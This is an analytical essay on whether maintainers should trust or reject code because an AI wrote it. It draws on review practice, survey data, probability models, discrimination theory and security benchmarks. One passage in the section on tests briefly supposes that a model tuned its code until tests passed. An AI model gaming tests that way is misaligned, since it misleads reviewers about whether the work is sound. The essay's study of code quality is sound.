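# AI authorship as a reason to trust or distrust code

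## How software projects decide what code to accept

Most software is the work of many people. Programmers at a company change each other's code every day, and open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to read, use and alter, also take changes from strangers. Maintainers are the people with authority to accept or refuse changes to a project. Now that language models can write working programs, maintainers can ask whether an AI wrote each change, a question that rarely arose a few years ago. Some refuse AI-written changes, while others view a change more favourably if a capable model wrote it.

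Both habits are versions of the authorship rule, which is to trust or reject code based on whether an AI model wrote it. Code is AI-written if most of its text came from a language model, no matter who prompted, edited or submitted it. Whether the rule makes sense depends partly on what else a maintainer can find out about a change and how much work that takes.

### From proposal to merge

In the Python Developer's Guide's *Lifecycle of a pull request*, the maintainers of CPython (the "core team") explain how outsiders can contribute a fix to CPython, the standard version of the Python programming language. One example is a bug in a component that writes log files. The component should start a new file at set times, but after one failed attempt, for example when the clocks change, it never tries again, and the old file grows without limit.

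Before the core team reviews a change to Python, the contributor copies the code, edits it, writes a test for the fix and runs the entire test suite, because a change in one part of Python can break another part that the contributor has never looked at. The core team rejects changes that lack proper tests. It also wants each change to be small, in the house style, and compatible with existing programs.

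The contributor then opens a pull request, which is a request for the project to accept a proposed change. On GitHub, the website where CPython keeps its code, a pull request is a page with a description, a discussion, the exact lines that changed and the results of automated checks. GitHub's *About pull requests* compares a pull request to a conversation.

Next, the project's machines automatically build the program with the change and run the tests again, which programmers call continuous integration. This uses the project's computer time. CPython's is limited, so the core team asks people not to trigger new runs without a good reason. A failed run can also print thousands of lines of output, and someone has to search them for the cause.

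Code review, in which people read and question a proposed change before accepting it, takes time. A careful CPython reviewer first reproduces the bug, then applies the change and confirms that the bug is gone, then looks for unusual cases the author may have missed. The reviewer sends comments to the author, who revises the change, and they repeat this until it is good enough. This work depends on goodwill, because "no one is employed to look at pull requests", according to the Python Developer's Guide. Far more people submit changes than can review them. Contributors should wait a month before sending a reminder, and many finished fixes go unused because nobody has read them. CPython has a team, but many important projects depend on one or two people, according to AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026).

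Merging a change means accepting it into the project's code. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* lists two common conditions for merging: another collaborator must approve the change, and it must pass every required check. *Accepting pull requests*, in the Python Developer's Guide, gives the core team's longer checklist, which covers whether people are still arguing about the change, whether it breaks existing programs without a strong reason, whether the documentation needs an update, and whether the contributor has signed the licensing agreement. Only the licensing item is about the person behind the change, and it concerns their legal permission, not their skill.

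Once code is merged, its faults affect people who never saw the pull request. Maintainers handle the bug reports and apply the fix to older versions, and users live with whatever the reviewers missed. A bad merge is easy to undo with a "Revert" button, which prepares a new pull request that cancels the old one. But somebody has to notice the fault first, and by then the project may have released the code.

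The weakness of this arrangement is that contributors decide how much work to put into a submission, but reviewers have to deal with it either way. A reviewer can spend an evening on code that a contributor carelessly put together in ten minutes. This imbalance is much of what maintainers have in mind when they complain about AI slop, their term for low-value AI-written submissions sent with little care or checking.

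### Degrees of AI authorship

"An AI wrote it" can mean very different things. In the mildest case, a programmer types half a line and a tool suggests the rest. Early products such as Tabnine worked this way, as *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) describes, and so did the first version of GitHub Copilot. Copilot later added a chat window. With chat, a programmer can describe a whole function (a named block of code that does one job), get a draft and paste it in.

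A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs programs and submits changes with little step-by-step direction. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from completion tools by their ability to turn a description of a task into a complete pull request. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites a figure of over 1,300 pull requests merged each week at the payments company Stripe in which agents wrote all the code.

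Programmers also rewrite drafts produced by a model. The text is still mostly the model's after light rewriting, but heavy rewriting may leave little except the general approach. Nobody can point to the edit at which the code stopped being AI-written.

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) distinguish AI assistance, where a person controls the process and AI supports it, from AI authorship, where an AI system seems to have produced a substantial part of the change. Reviewers usually have to guess which it is from the description, the tests and the contributor's behavior, because they rarely have line-by-line provenance, the record of which person, model and process produced a piece of code.

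A person can design and review code that an AI writes. Over Christmas 2025 Matteo Collina, a member of the technical steering committee of Node.js (a widely used program for running JavaScript on servers), began building a virtual file system for it, which lets programs treat data in memory as though it were files on a disk. The pull request came to almost 14,000 lines, whereas the median pull request was 72 lines in June 2026 across the 400-odd companies in DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026). Collina built the file system with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In Platformatic's *Why Node.js needs a virtual file system*, Collina explained that the agent did the tedious work of writing every variant of every file operation, the tests and the documentation, while Collina concentrated on the architecture and interface design and reviewed every line.

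At least eight other people then gave feedback or approval. One of them, Joyee Cheung, closely questioned the security of the feature that makes the virtual files visible to the rest of a program, and found an internal function that the change should not have exposed.

The share of a code change that AI wrote is a poor guide to how much human judgement went into it, and a worse guide to how much damage it could do. A model may write most of the text while a person makes most of the decisions. When an agent finds, writes and submits a one-line repair unaided, all of the text is AI-written, but a reviewer might check it in a minute.

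### How much new code AI writes

The best current figure for how much code AI agents write comes from *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers by JetBrains, which sells programming tools. Between May and July 2026, JetBrains asked developers what percentage of the code they had produced for work in the previous month fit each of three descriptions. On average, they said that AI agents had fully generated about 47% of it, and that they had written about 38% themselves with some AI assistance and about 27% with no AI.

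Those numbers add up to 112% because respondents chose ranges, such as 21–40%, and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. Scaling them to total 100% would put the agents' share closer to 42%. The figure also relies on developers' memories and gives each developer equal weight, regardless of how much code they produced. In one respect, it probably understates the share of AI-written code, since some of the "assisted" code must also consist mostly of a model's text.

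Developers vary widely around the average. About 22% get more than 80% of their code from agents, while people who work mainly in C (the language of CPython) and C++ still write 38% of their code by hand.

Other published figures measure different things. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. DX got 51.9% from developers' own estimates, counting only code that AI generated "without major human rewrites". EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) presented Google's number alongside two industry surveys and pointed out that averaging them would not give an industry-wide share, because the populations and definitions differ.

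Counting visible traces gives much lower numbers. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) sampled 1,990 recent public pull requests on GitHub in late November and found a coding agent's mark on 17.8%. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found explicit marks on 5.32% of July 2026 commits (saved sets of edits) in the code behind the most heavily used open-source packages, up from 0.48% the previous August.

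These figures are minimums, because many agents work under the developer's own name and leave no trace to count. Even where traces exist, one kind of search misses most of them. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, combined several methods and identified 850,157 commits by Claude Code. The usual method, which looks only for the agent's own account, would have found 28,154. The gap between 47% and 5% must come partly from undeclared use and partly from a real difference between paid work and critical open-source projects, but nobody has measured the share of each.

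### Three claims about AI-written code

By the time InfoQ's *NodeJS Proposes Built-In Virtual File System, Sparking Debate Over AI-Generated Contributions* (2026) covered Collina's pull request, it had grown to about 19,000 lines and had led Fedor Indutny, a long-time contributor to Node.js, to launch a petition to keep AI-generated code out of the project's core. The petition raised concerns about whether reviewers could adequately verify so much machine-generated code and whether it was compatible with the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement in which contributors certify that they have the right to submit their code. Some commenters answered that if they would trust anyone to try this, it was Collina. That may be a fair reply to the concern about quality, but it doesn't address the concern about the certificate, because a trusted engineer can be just as unsure as anyone else of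 the legal standing of a model's output.

People in these disputes tend to run together three claims that need different support.

One argument for distrusting AI-written code is that AI authorship is evidence of low quality. This is a statistical claim that measurement can settle, at least for particular models and kinds of work. Veracode, which sells code verification, argues in its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* that models often produce insecure code, so companies should verify it. Even where the claim holds on average, it may be of little help in judging a particular change, and it can become outdated when a better model appears.

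Another claim is that AI authorship calls for closer review. This is about where reviewers should focus their limited attention, and it could be right even if AI-written code were no worse than human-written code, for instance because nobody submitting it can explain it. If automated tests easily caught the extra faults, closer review might be unnecessary even if AI-written code were worse. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners and found that 61.1% want more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request than a human-written one. Part of the reason seems to be uncertainty about who is responsible for the code. Unclear ownership was named by 29.3% as a reason to stop and ask for more information about an AI-written change, against 14.6% for a human-written one. These are self-reports, which may differ from what reviewers actually do.

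The last claim is that AI authorship is reason enough to refuse code, whatever its quality. Some projects ban AI-written code outright for reasons unrelated to quality, and the worry about the certificate is another such reason. Because this claim would rule out even a flawless change, counting bugs can neither support nor refute it.

CPython's *Guidelines for using AI tools*, in the Python Developer's Guide, makes submitters responsible for their changes whatever tools they used. Disclosing AI use is welcome but optional, and maintainers may close unproductive pull requests whether or not AI was involved. AI output does require extra checking, but by the submitter, who must review the work in detail and be able to explain it in their own words. Node.js's *Virtual File System* now describes a virtual file system as an experimental feature that works only when a user switches it on.

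Authorship can also be a reason to trust code, when a capable model wrote it. *I still care about the code* (2025), an essay in a series by technologists at the consultancy Thoughtworks, rejects a common form of this view, which holds that soon nobody will need to look at code, just as almost nobody now looks at assembly, the low-level instructions underneath ordinary programs. The essay argues that a compiler, the tool that produces those instructions, predictably turns the same input into the same output, while a language model does not. So the programmer has to keep weighing how bad a fault would be, how likely it is, and how likely someone is to catch it. A better model makes faults less likely, but a failure in a payment system is just as serious, and the chance of catching one still depends largely on tests and review.

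It is hard to tell how many people treat AI authorship as a reason to trust code. Amplifying looked at 268 merged pull requests by agents, leaving out small personal projects, and found that 56% went in without review by any human other than the author. Some of this is probably blind trust, but the count doesn't distinguish an owner who read every line before merging from one who read nothing. Review is also getting thinner in general. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,000 repositories of AI developers and AI-related projects, where reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for pull requests both with and without signs of AI use. Some of those without signs were surely AI-written too, but reviewers who didn't know a model was involved could not have relaxed because of it. Trust in AI is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

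## What knowing the author tells you about the code

A maintainer who closes a pull request because it looks AI-written is judging one change by the group it seems to belong to. They reason that AI-written code is often bad, so this change probably is too. The strength of that inference depends on how much worse AI-written code is than other code, and on how well the maintainer can recognize it.

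One formula covers both. Call a submission defective if the project should not merge it as it stands. Let qA be the defective share of AI-written submissions and qH the defective share of human-written ones. A cue is any sign that makes a reviewer think an AI wrote the code, such as a tag or a familiar style, and P(X | Y) means the probability of X given Y. If the cue reveals nothing about quality beyond what it reveals about authorship, then

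P(defective | cue) − P(defective | no cue) = (qA − qH) × [P(AI | cue) − P(AI | no cue)]

The left side is how much more often flagged submissions are defective than unflagged ones, which is what the maintainer wants to know. On the right, qA − qH is the difference in defect rate between AI and human code, which researchers can try to measure. The bracket measures how well the cue separates AI code from human code, from 0 for a useless cue to 1 for a perfect one. The formula holds because the flagged and unflagged groups are each a mixture of AI and human code, so each group's defect rate is a weighted average of qA and qH. The difference between the two averages is therefore qA − qH multiplied by the difference in the groups' shares of AI code.

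The difference in quality between AI-written and human-written code is multiplied by your ability to tell them apart, so if either is zero, guessing who wrote the code doesn't help you judge it, however large the other is.

When code has a feature that suggests AI wrote it, the probability that AI did may be lower than a confident reviewer thinks. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined why maintainers of free software flag or close submissions as slop. Some reasons were concrete, such as a failed build, but others amounted to an impression that the submission looked AI-generated.

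P(AI | no cue), the probability that code with no visible sign of AI was still written by AI, is easy to overlook. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) found visible signs of AI in 8.4% of 23,237 pull requests, but in 68.8% of those sampled from one project, ClickHouse. Because so much AI use leaves no trace, a missing mark is weak evidence of a human author. As the amount of unmarked AI code in the queue grows, the difference between P(AI | cue) and P(AI | no cue) shrinks.

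### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a project receives 100 submissions, half of them AI-written. Defects appear in 70% of the AI-written submissions (qA = 0.7) and 40% of the human-written ones (qH = 0.4). A cue used to identify AI authorship correctly flags 80% of the AI-written submissions and wrongly flags 20% of the human-written ones.

| | AI-written, defective | AI-written, acceptable | Human, defective | Human, acceptable | Defective share |
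|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (50) | 28 | 12 | 4 | 6 | 64% |
| Unflagged (50) | 7 | 3 | 16 | 24 | 46% |

AI wrote 80% of the flagged code and 20% of the unflagged code, a difference of 60 percentage points. The 30-point gap between AI and human code therefore shrinks to an 18-point gap between flagged and unflagged code (0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18).

Whether the 18-point difference should change what the maintainer does depends on how long a review takes. Suppose each review takes one hour, catches every defect, and yields a benefit worth 2.5 hours if the change is acceptable. Then a submission is worth reviewing only if its chance of being acceptable is above 1/2.5, or 40%. Flagged submissions are acceptable 36% of the time, so an hour spent reviewing one returns 0.9 hours on average, compared with 1.35 hours for an unflagged one. Under these assumptions, the maintainer should follow the authorship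 rule and close flagged submissions without reading them.

Closing the flagged pile saves only slightly more time than it loses. It saves 50 hours but gives up 18 acceptable changes worth 2.5 hours each, or 45 hours in total. If each were worth 3 hours, the pile would be worth reading. People wrote six of the 18 lost changes themselves, and those six are a fifth of all the good human work in the queue.

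If the models improve until qA = 0.45 and nothing else changes, the defective share is 44% in the flagged pile and 41% in the unflagged pile. With a gap of only 3 points, both piles are well worth reading. A maintainer who keeps closing flagged work now throws away 28 acceptable changes, worth 70 hours, to save 50 hours. The cue still identifies AI-written work as accurately as before, so the maintainer would not notice from using it that the rule had stopped working.

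Even the original 30-point gap is a poor guide to individual cases. If you pick one AI-written and one human-written submission at random, the AI-written one is worse 42% of the time, the human-written one is worse 12% of the time, and in the remaining 46% both are acceptable or both are defective. At qA = 0.45 the first two figures are 27% and 22%, so either submission is almost equally likely to be the worse one. *A few possible definitions of "discrimination"* argues more generally that a difference between groups usually gives the right answer about individuals only when the difference is very large.

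A cue can also be reliable without separating the piles very well. For example, an optional disclosure line might never appear on human code but appear on only a fifth of AI code. Everything with the line is then AI-written, but so is 44% of everything without it. With qA back at 0.7, the gap is about 17 points, nearly the same as for the error-prone cue. No human author is wrongly flagged this time, but the rule would reject only ten submissions in a hundred, all from people who disclosed using AI, while 40 undisclosed AI-written ones would go through to review.

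### Tests and screening off

The discussion so far has assumed that the maintainer knows only the cue about a submission. Usually the maintainer has better evidence, such as a test.

Suppose a test passes 95% of good code and 10% of bad code, and the maintainer knows for certain who wrote what, so the gap starts at the full 30 points (70% of AI code is bad, compared with 40% of human code). Of 100 AI-written submissions, on average 7 of the 70 bad ones and 28.5 of the 30 good ones pass, so about 20% of the AI code that passes is defective. The same calculation for human code gives about 7%, which reduces the gap to 13 points. With a stricter test that passes only 1% of bad code, the figures are 2.4% and 0.7%, a gap of about 2 points.

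This is an approximate case of screening off, a term from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* defines C as screening A off from E if P(E | A & C) = P(E | C). In other words, once you know C, learning A doesn't change the probability of E. For example, a falling barometer is evidence that a storm is coming, but if you already know that the air pressure has dropped, the reading adds nothing, because the pressure causes both. Screening off also happens when A causes C and C causes E.

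In a given setting, the same code behaves the same way whoever wrote it. A reader who fully understood the code and the system around it would therefore learn nothing more about its behaviour from knowing the author. Real reviewers only partly understand and test the code, so their review reduces what they can learn from knowing the author but doesn't eliminate it.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, applies the same idea to experts. If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a strange claim about rocks, it is sensible to believe the geologist. If both then give equally good, full technical arguments and the references check out, the geologist's advantage nearly disappears. Yudkowsky adds two qualifications that also matter for code. The listener has to be able to follow the argument, and the expert's authority still carries some weight, because an expert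 is more likely to know of opposing evidence that the argument left out. For example, a programmer with ten years on a project may know that an old system depends on a function's odd behaviour, even though no test covers it.

One reason authorship can still matter after a strict test is that some mistakes take a long time to repair. The AI code that passed the 1% test is still more than three times as likely to be defective as the human code that passed it, because the test cuts the odds of a defect by the same factor in both groups. If a bad merge takes ten hours to repair, the remaining gap is worth about ten minutes of a reviewer's time per change. If it takes a thousand hours, the gap is worth 17 hours, and it would be reasonable to read the AI-written changes more closely.

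Bad AI code and bad human code may also fail the test at different rates. Suppose the looser test passes 20% of bad AI code, perhaps because the model adjusted its code until the tests passed, but still only 10% of bad human code. Then 33% of the AI code that passes is defective, against 7% of the human code, which restores most of the original gap. Reviewers may suspect something like this. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, practitioners put more weight on their own reasoning than on tests or explanations before approving an AI-written change.

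Still, a test changes the decision about what to read. About 80% of the AI-written submissions that pass the looser test in its original form are acceptable, so an hour of review yields two acceptable submissions. If the test takes little effort to run, the maintainer should run it before looking at the authorship cue. Review time is then no longer a reason to close AI-written code unread.

### When the cue tracks carelessness

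The formula assumes that flagged AI code is no worse than unflagged AI code, which is often doubtful. Someone who checks a model's draft, cuts what isn't needed and rewrites the description in their own words removes many of the signs that a model was involved, so code that still looks AI-written may be code that nobody checked or edited.

In the invented queue, qA could stay at 0.7 overall while flagged AI submissions were 80% defective and unflagged ones 30%. With human submissions included, the flagged pile would then be 72% defective and the unflagged pile 38%. That 34-point gap is wider than the 30 points the maintainer would get from knowing every author for certain. The cue could be useful even if AI and human code were equally good on average, because it would still separate careless submissions from careful ones.

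I think this is the best defence of the maintainer who goes by "looks AI to me".

If carelessness predicts the defects, the maintainer can look for it directly instead of relying on whether AI wrote the change. A change that doesn't build is a bad sign whoever wrote it. Rahman and colleagues' respondents leaned toward this view. For AI-written changes, they cared more about the expertise of the person prompting the model and the size of the change than about the usual authorship cues.

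The bias can also go in the opposite direction. The people who voluntarily disclose AI use may be mostly conscientious, in which case labelled AI code is better than unlabelled AI code and the formula underrates the labelled code. A maintainer therefore shouldn't treat a voluntary label the same way as a stylistic tell, even though both are cues to AI authorship.

### Is it a fallacy to judge code by its source?

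People who object to the authorship rule sometimes call it a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from. LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy* counts this as a fallacy only when the origin is irrelevant to the claim. Authorship is relevant to code quality if qA and qH differ, so in that case the rule doesn't commit the fallacy.

Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, works out when the origin of a belief is a good reason to think it true or false. If a process usually produces true beliefs, then learning that a belief came from it is a good reason to accept the belief. But learning that a belief came from an unreliable process doesn't show that it is false. A magic eight-ball, for example, is unreliable but still gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question half the time. The origin of a belief shows that it is false only if the process is "anti-reliable",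 meaning that it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. Klement thinks such processes are rare.

These exceptions are less rare in programming. A yes-or-no question has one wrong answer, but a program can go wrong in countless ways, so a haphazard process will nearly always produce a broken one. Klement's exceptions include an astrologer who makes very detailed predictions about someone's life, and a program is more like those predictions than like a yes-or-no answer. The maintainer also doesn't need AI code to be mostly bad. In the worked example, the threshold between reading and not reading the code was a 60% defect rate, which was determined by the price of a review.

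The charge of genetic fallacy has more force once the maintainer has looked at the code. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* explains that a liar's testimony deserves little credit, but a liar's argument is valid or invalid regardless of who gives it. Unread code is like testimony, since the maintainer has only the submitter's word that it works, while code the maintainer has read and tested is more like an argument. A maintainer who has reviewed a change, found nothing wrong, and still rejects it as bad code because a model wrote it is close to committing the fallacy, unless they have reason to think the review missed something.

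Klement also points out that new information can overturn this kind of inference. A man in a business suit who walks into a convenience store is probably going to buy something, but that is no longer a good guess if he is also wearing a ski mask and holding a pistol. Similarly, "AI wrote it, so it's probably bad" can be a fair guess when nothing else is known about a submission, but a poor one when the engineer who submitted it reviewed every line.

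### The comparison with statistical discrimination

Economists have studied the same inference in hiring. They call it statistical discrimination when an employer uses the average of a group to judge a member whose ability the employer can't see, and taste-based discrimination when the employer simply dislikes the group. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, sets out the standard model, by Edmund Phelps. The employer sees a noisy signal of a worker's productivity, such as a test score, and estimates

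expected productivity = w × signal + (1 − w) × group average

where w = (variance of productivity) / (variance of productivity + variance of the noise). If the noise is as large as the real variation between workers, w is one half and the group average counts as much as the worker's own score. If the noise variance is a ninth of the productivity variance, the group average gets a weight of only 10%. With no noise it gets none, which is screening off again.

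In the model, two equally good groups can also be treated differently. If the signal is noisier for one group, both high and low scores from that group count for less. A tidy description might be a noisier signal of careful work when an AI wrote it, since AIs write tidy descriptions for bad code too. A reviewer could then reasonably give it less credit even if qA and qH were equal.

All of this assumes that the employer's beliefs about the groups are right. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, reviewed nearly three decades of economics papers on discrimination and found that fewer than 7% accounted for wrong beliefs. The omission matters because an employer with a false belief can behave exactly like a prejudiced one. Similarly, a closed pull request looks the same whether the maintainer dislikes AI, knows the current defect rates, or is judging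 by the models of two years ago. Bohren and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, giving people accurate information and seeing whether their decisions change. A maintainer with an outdated belief should respond to new defect rates, while one who objects on legal grounds won't. It would be a mistake to call that legal objection a matter of taste just because it isn't about quality.

Wrong beliefs can last a long time if nobody tests them. Onuchic describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici in which a firm has one task and two workers who are almost equally promising. In some jobs, such as flying a plane, most news is bad because nobody reports an uneventful flight. The firm starts with the worker it slightly prefers and keeps that worker until something goes wrong, so it may never try the other one. Maintaining software is similar, since users report bugs and rarely write about code that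 works. A maintainer who closes every flagged submission unread will never find out that qA has dropped from 0.7 to 0.45.

The belief can also be self-fulfilling. In a model by Coate and Loury, which Onuchic also covers, workers decide whether to invest in training that the employer can't observe directly. If the employer expects little of a group, its members gain less from training, so fewer of them train and the low expectation proves correct. Contributors who use AI similarly decide whether to spend an evening checking the model's work. If maintainers will close the pull request either way, the evening is wasted. Unlike most workers in these models, though, contributors can often hide which group they belong to, and a strict rule gives them a reason to do so.

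### Fairness to the contributor

Judging someone by an accurate average can still be unfair. In *Differences That Make a Difference*, Hinsch describes an ambitious young woman whose employer hesitates to promote her because women her age more often leave their careers for family reasons. The statistic may be correct, but she never considered leaving. The six people in the worked example who wrote good code by hand and had it closed as AI-written could make the same complaint.

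The comparison with race or sex is limited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* describes a widely discussed view that discrimination requires a socially salient trait, one that affects how people treat each other across many areas of life. Using a coding agent isn't such a trait, and contributors can usually choose not to use one. But a person wrongly taken for an AI user has no such choice. And if a cue such as an unusually formal style mostly flagged people writing in a second language, the rule could amount to indirect discrimination, in which a rule that doesn't mention a group disadvantages its members.

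Scholes (2014) gives a closer comparison in *You Are Not Worth the Risk*. An employer with twelve good applicants and five interview slots drops the two smokers because smokers are less productive on average. This is often legal, and several philosophers see little wrong with it. Scholes argues that it is still a moral concern because it can be degrading to the applicants and limits their freedom in an important part of life. The argument is weaker for pull requests, since having one closed usually harms someone much less than missing out on a job, but it gets stronger where contributions help people find work.

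A project's promises matter too. *The Ethics and Etiquette of Statistical Discrimination*, an essay in an economist's newsletter, points out that professors grade students on classroom performance alone, even though outside information would make predictions more accurate, because judging people as individuals is part of what universities sell. A project breaks a similar promise when it publishes a checklist about the code and then closes submissions over a guess about the author. Announcing an AI ban in advance avoids this, though the project still owes something to the people it flags by mistake.

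The same essay suggests a norm of giving people a chance when there is little to lose. In the worked example, the maintainer loses six minutes on average by reading a flagged submission. By reading five of the fifty, picked at random, the maintainer could expect to lose about half an hour, but would learn over time whether the flagged pile was still as bad as they believed. A 14,000-line pull request could waste far more of the maintainer's time, so it is more reasonable to ask the contributor for evidence or a smaller change before anyone starts reading.

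## How AI-written code scores in controlled tests

The defect rates in the worked example were made up. Researchers can look for real ones in a controlled test, by giving a model a fixed set of programming tasks and judging the code it writes. Nobody picks the easy tasks, repairs the code or decides not to submit it, so the result reflects the model more than the person using it. But the formula needs the difference between qA and qH, which researchers can measure only if people do the same tasks, and that doesn't happen in some of the best-known tests.

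### Early tests of Copilot

Early distrust of AI-written code had a basis. GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021, and by August *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) had measured how often its suggestions were insecure. The researchers wrote 89 short, unfinished programs, each of which could be completed safely or with a well-known security flaw, and asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs contained the flaw.

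In one test, Copilot had to write a function that greets a visitor by name on a web page. One suggestion put the name straight into the page, so an attacker could send out a link with a script in place of the name, and the script would run in the browser of anyone who clicked it. The next suggestion on Copilot's list was the same line with one extra step that makes such a script harmless. A programmer who didn't know what that step did had no reason to prefer the safer version.

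Pearce and colleagues deliberately chose risky situations, so the 40% isn't the rate at which Copilot wrote insecure code in everyday use. They also tested no human programmers, so we can't tell from their study whether Copilot was worse than people, or by how much.

Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) tried to compare Copilot with human programmers in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* They found 152 places in real C and C++ projects where a programmer had introduced a security flaw, gave Copilot the code as it stood just before, and let it continue. Copilot reproduced the flaw about 33% of the time and wrote the eventual fix about 25% of the time. They concluded that Copilot was not as bad as human developers at introducing vulnerabilities.

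The study used only cases that a human had got wrong, so the human failure rate was 100% by design, and almost anyone would have done better, including the same programmers on another attempt. It therefore doesn't show how often people write flawed code in general. The result does suggest that Copilot wasn't simply repeating people's mistakes, although it repeated older flaws more often than recent ones.

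In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 participants security-related programming tasks in several languages. Some participants had an assistant built on codex-davinci-002, an early OpenAI coding model, and the others worked without one. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

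For a maintainer, the misplaced confidence may be the worse of the two findings. A contributor's assurance that they have checked a change is normally some evidence that it is sound, but in this experiment the people with less secure code were more willing to vouch for it. The experiment was small, and the model is now several generations old. Still, a maintainer in 2022 had decent evidence for reading security-sensitive code more closely when an AI had helped write it.

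### Security tests of newer models

Veracode has run a test much like the one by Pearce and colleagues on more than 100 models. The test, described in Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025), has 80 tasks, five for each pairing of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) with four kinds of flaw. Each task is a short function with a few lines missing and a comment describing what those lines should do.

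In the sample task, the model completes a Python function that opens a database. According to a comment in the code, the function should then fetch every column from the "users" table where the ID matches the one the user typed. The model can paste the typed text straight into the database command, or it can use a prepared statement, which keeps the text separate from the command. Both versions work when someone types an ordinary ID, but in the pasted version an attacker can type part of a command instead and make the database return everyone's records. This attack is called SQL injection. Veracode runs its own scanning software on the finished function, and the model passes if the scanner doesn't find the flaw.

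Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports an average pass rate of 56% in the July 2026 round, compared with 55% in the first report. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest of the eleven new models, at 68%, and six scored between 50% and 53%.

The average is weaker evidence of a standstill than it looks. According to Veracode, it covers more than 100 models tracked since testing began, so a few new ones hardly change it. If 100 older models averaged 55% and all eleven new ones had matched GPT-5.5's 68%, the overall average would still be only about 56%. The individual scores are better evidence, since most of the new models are near 50% and GPT-5.5 is below the 72% that GPT-5 Mini reached in October 2025. With 80 tasks, however, that four-point difference is about three tasks, so it could be due to chance.

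Veracode deliberately left security out of the prompts, because programmers often don't realise that a request has security implications. This makes the test a reasonable measure of what models do by default. But a contributor can ask for safe code, and a project can put that request in the standing instructions that a coding agent reads.

Veracode also reports no results for human programmers on the 80 tasks. People given the same functions, with no hint that security mattered, might have failed many of them too. The 56% is therefore some evidence about qA on a set of risky tasks, but there is no qH to compare it with.

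Pass rates differ enormously between the four flaws. Veracode gives 83% for SQL injection and 87% for weak encryption, but 15% for cross-site scripting, which is the flaw in Copilot's greeting page, and 12% for log injection, where an attacker's text creates false entries in a program's records. (A plain average of these four rates is about 49%, and the company doesn't explain how that fits with the 56%.)

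The split is probably due to how much information about the rest of the program each task requires. Prepared statements are always a safe choice, so a model can avoid SQL injection by using them every time. Whether a program has to clean text before displaying or logging it depends on where the text came from, which the models cannot determine, as Veracode acknowledges, because each task shows only one function. Half of the tasks involve displaying or logging text, which lowers every model's average.

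A programmer in the same position would look through the rest of the code, and a coding agent could too, but Veracode tested models without an agent's tools. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) argues that models would struggle even with more context, because following data through many functions and files is hard. That may be true, but the test can't show whether it is, because each task had only one function.

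Veracode sells security tools, so alarming results are good for its business, as The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026) pointed out. That doesn't make the scores false, but it is a reason to examine the choices that affect them, such as leaving security out of the prompts, and to interpret the 44% failure rate carefully. That rate is for unreviewed code on risky tasks, and the share of AI-written code that reaches users with a security hole may be much lower.

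### Maintainers' verdicts on code that passed its tests

A scanner can detect known flaws in code, but not whether a maintainer would want it. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, put that question to maintainers. It started from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems reported to open-source projects. A coding agent writes a fix for each problem, which counts as solved if the fix passes a set of automated tests.

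METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects to review 296 AI-written fixes as if they were ordinary pull requests. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). The fixes came from GPT-5 and four of Anthropic's Claude models, released between mid-2024 and September 2025. All but 31 had passed the automated tests. METR used those 31 to check whether the tests were rejecting good fixes, and found that they had done so for only one of 27 problems.

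The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged. Nobody told them which fixes came from people and which from AI. For each fix, they decided whether to merge it or request changes, and they gave the main reason for any changes they requested.

The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the 47 human fixes, although the projects had accepted all of them, so a verdict can depend heavily on who reviews a change and under what conditions. METR therefore counted a 68% merge rate as a score of 100%, which means a model with 34% of its fixes merged would score 50%. On that scale, the models' scores from the maintainers averaged about 24 percentage points below their scores from the automated tests, compared with about 35 points without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI fixes that pass the tests, even after allowing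 for noise in their decisions.

The 24-point gap is between two ways of marking the same AI code, not between AI and human code. But METR also found that, among fixes that had passed the tests, maintainers merged a smaller share of the AI ones than of the human ones. So in this study, authorship still helped predict whether a fix would be merged, even after it had passed the tests.

The human fixes, however, were final versions, usually revised after review, while the agents had one attempt and no feedback. Some of the difference probably comes from comparing first drafts with finished work. METR says it isn't comparing AI and people on equal terms, and it expects that better prompting could remove many of the problems.

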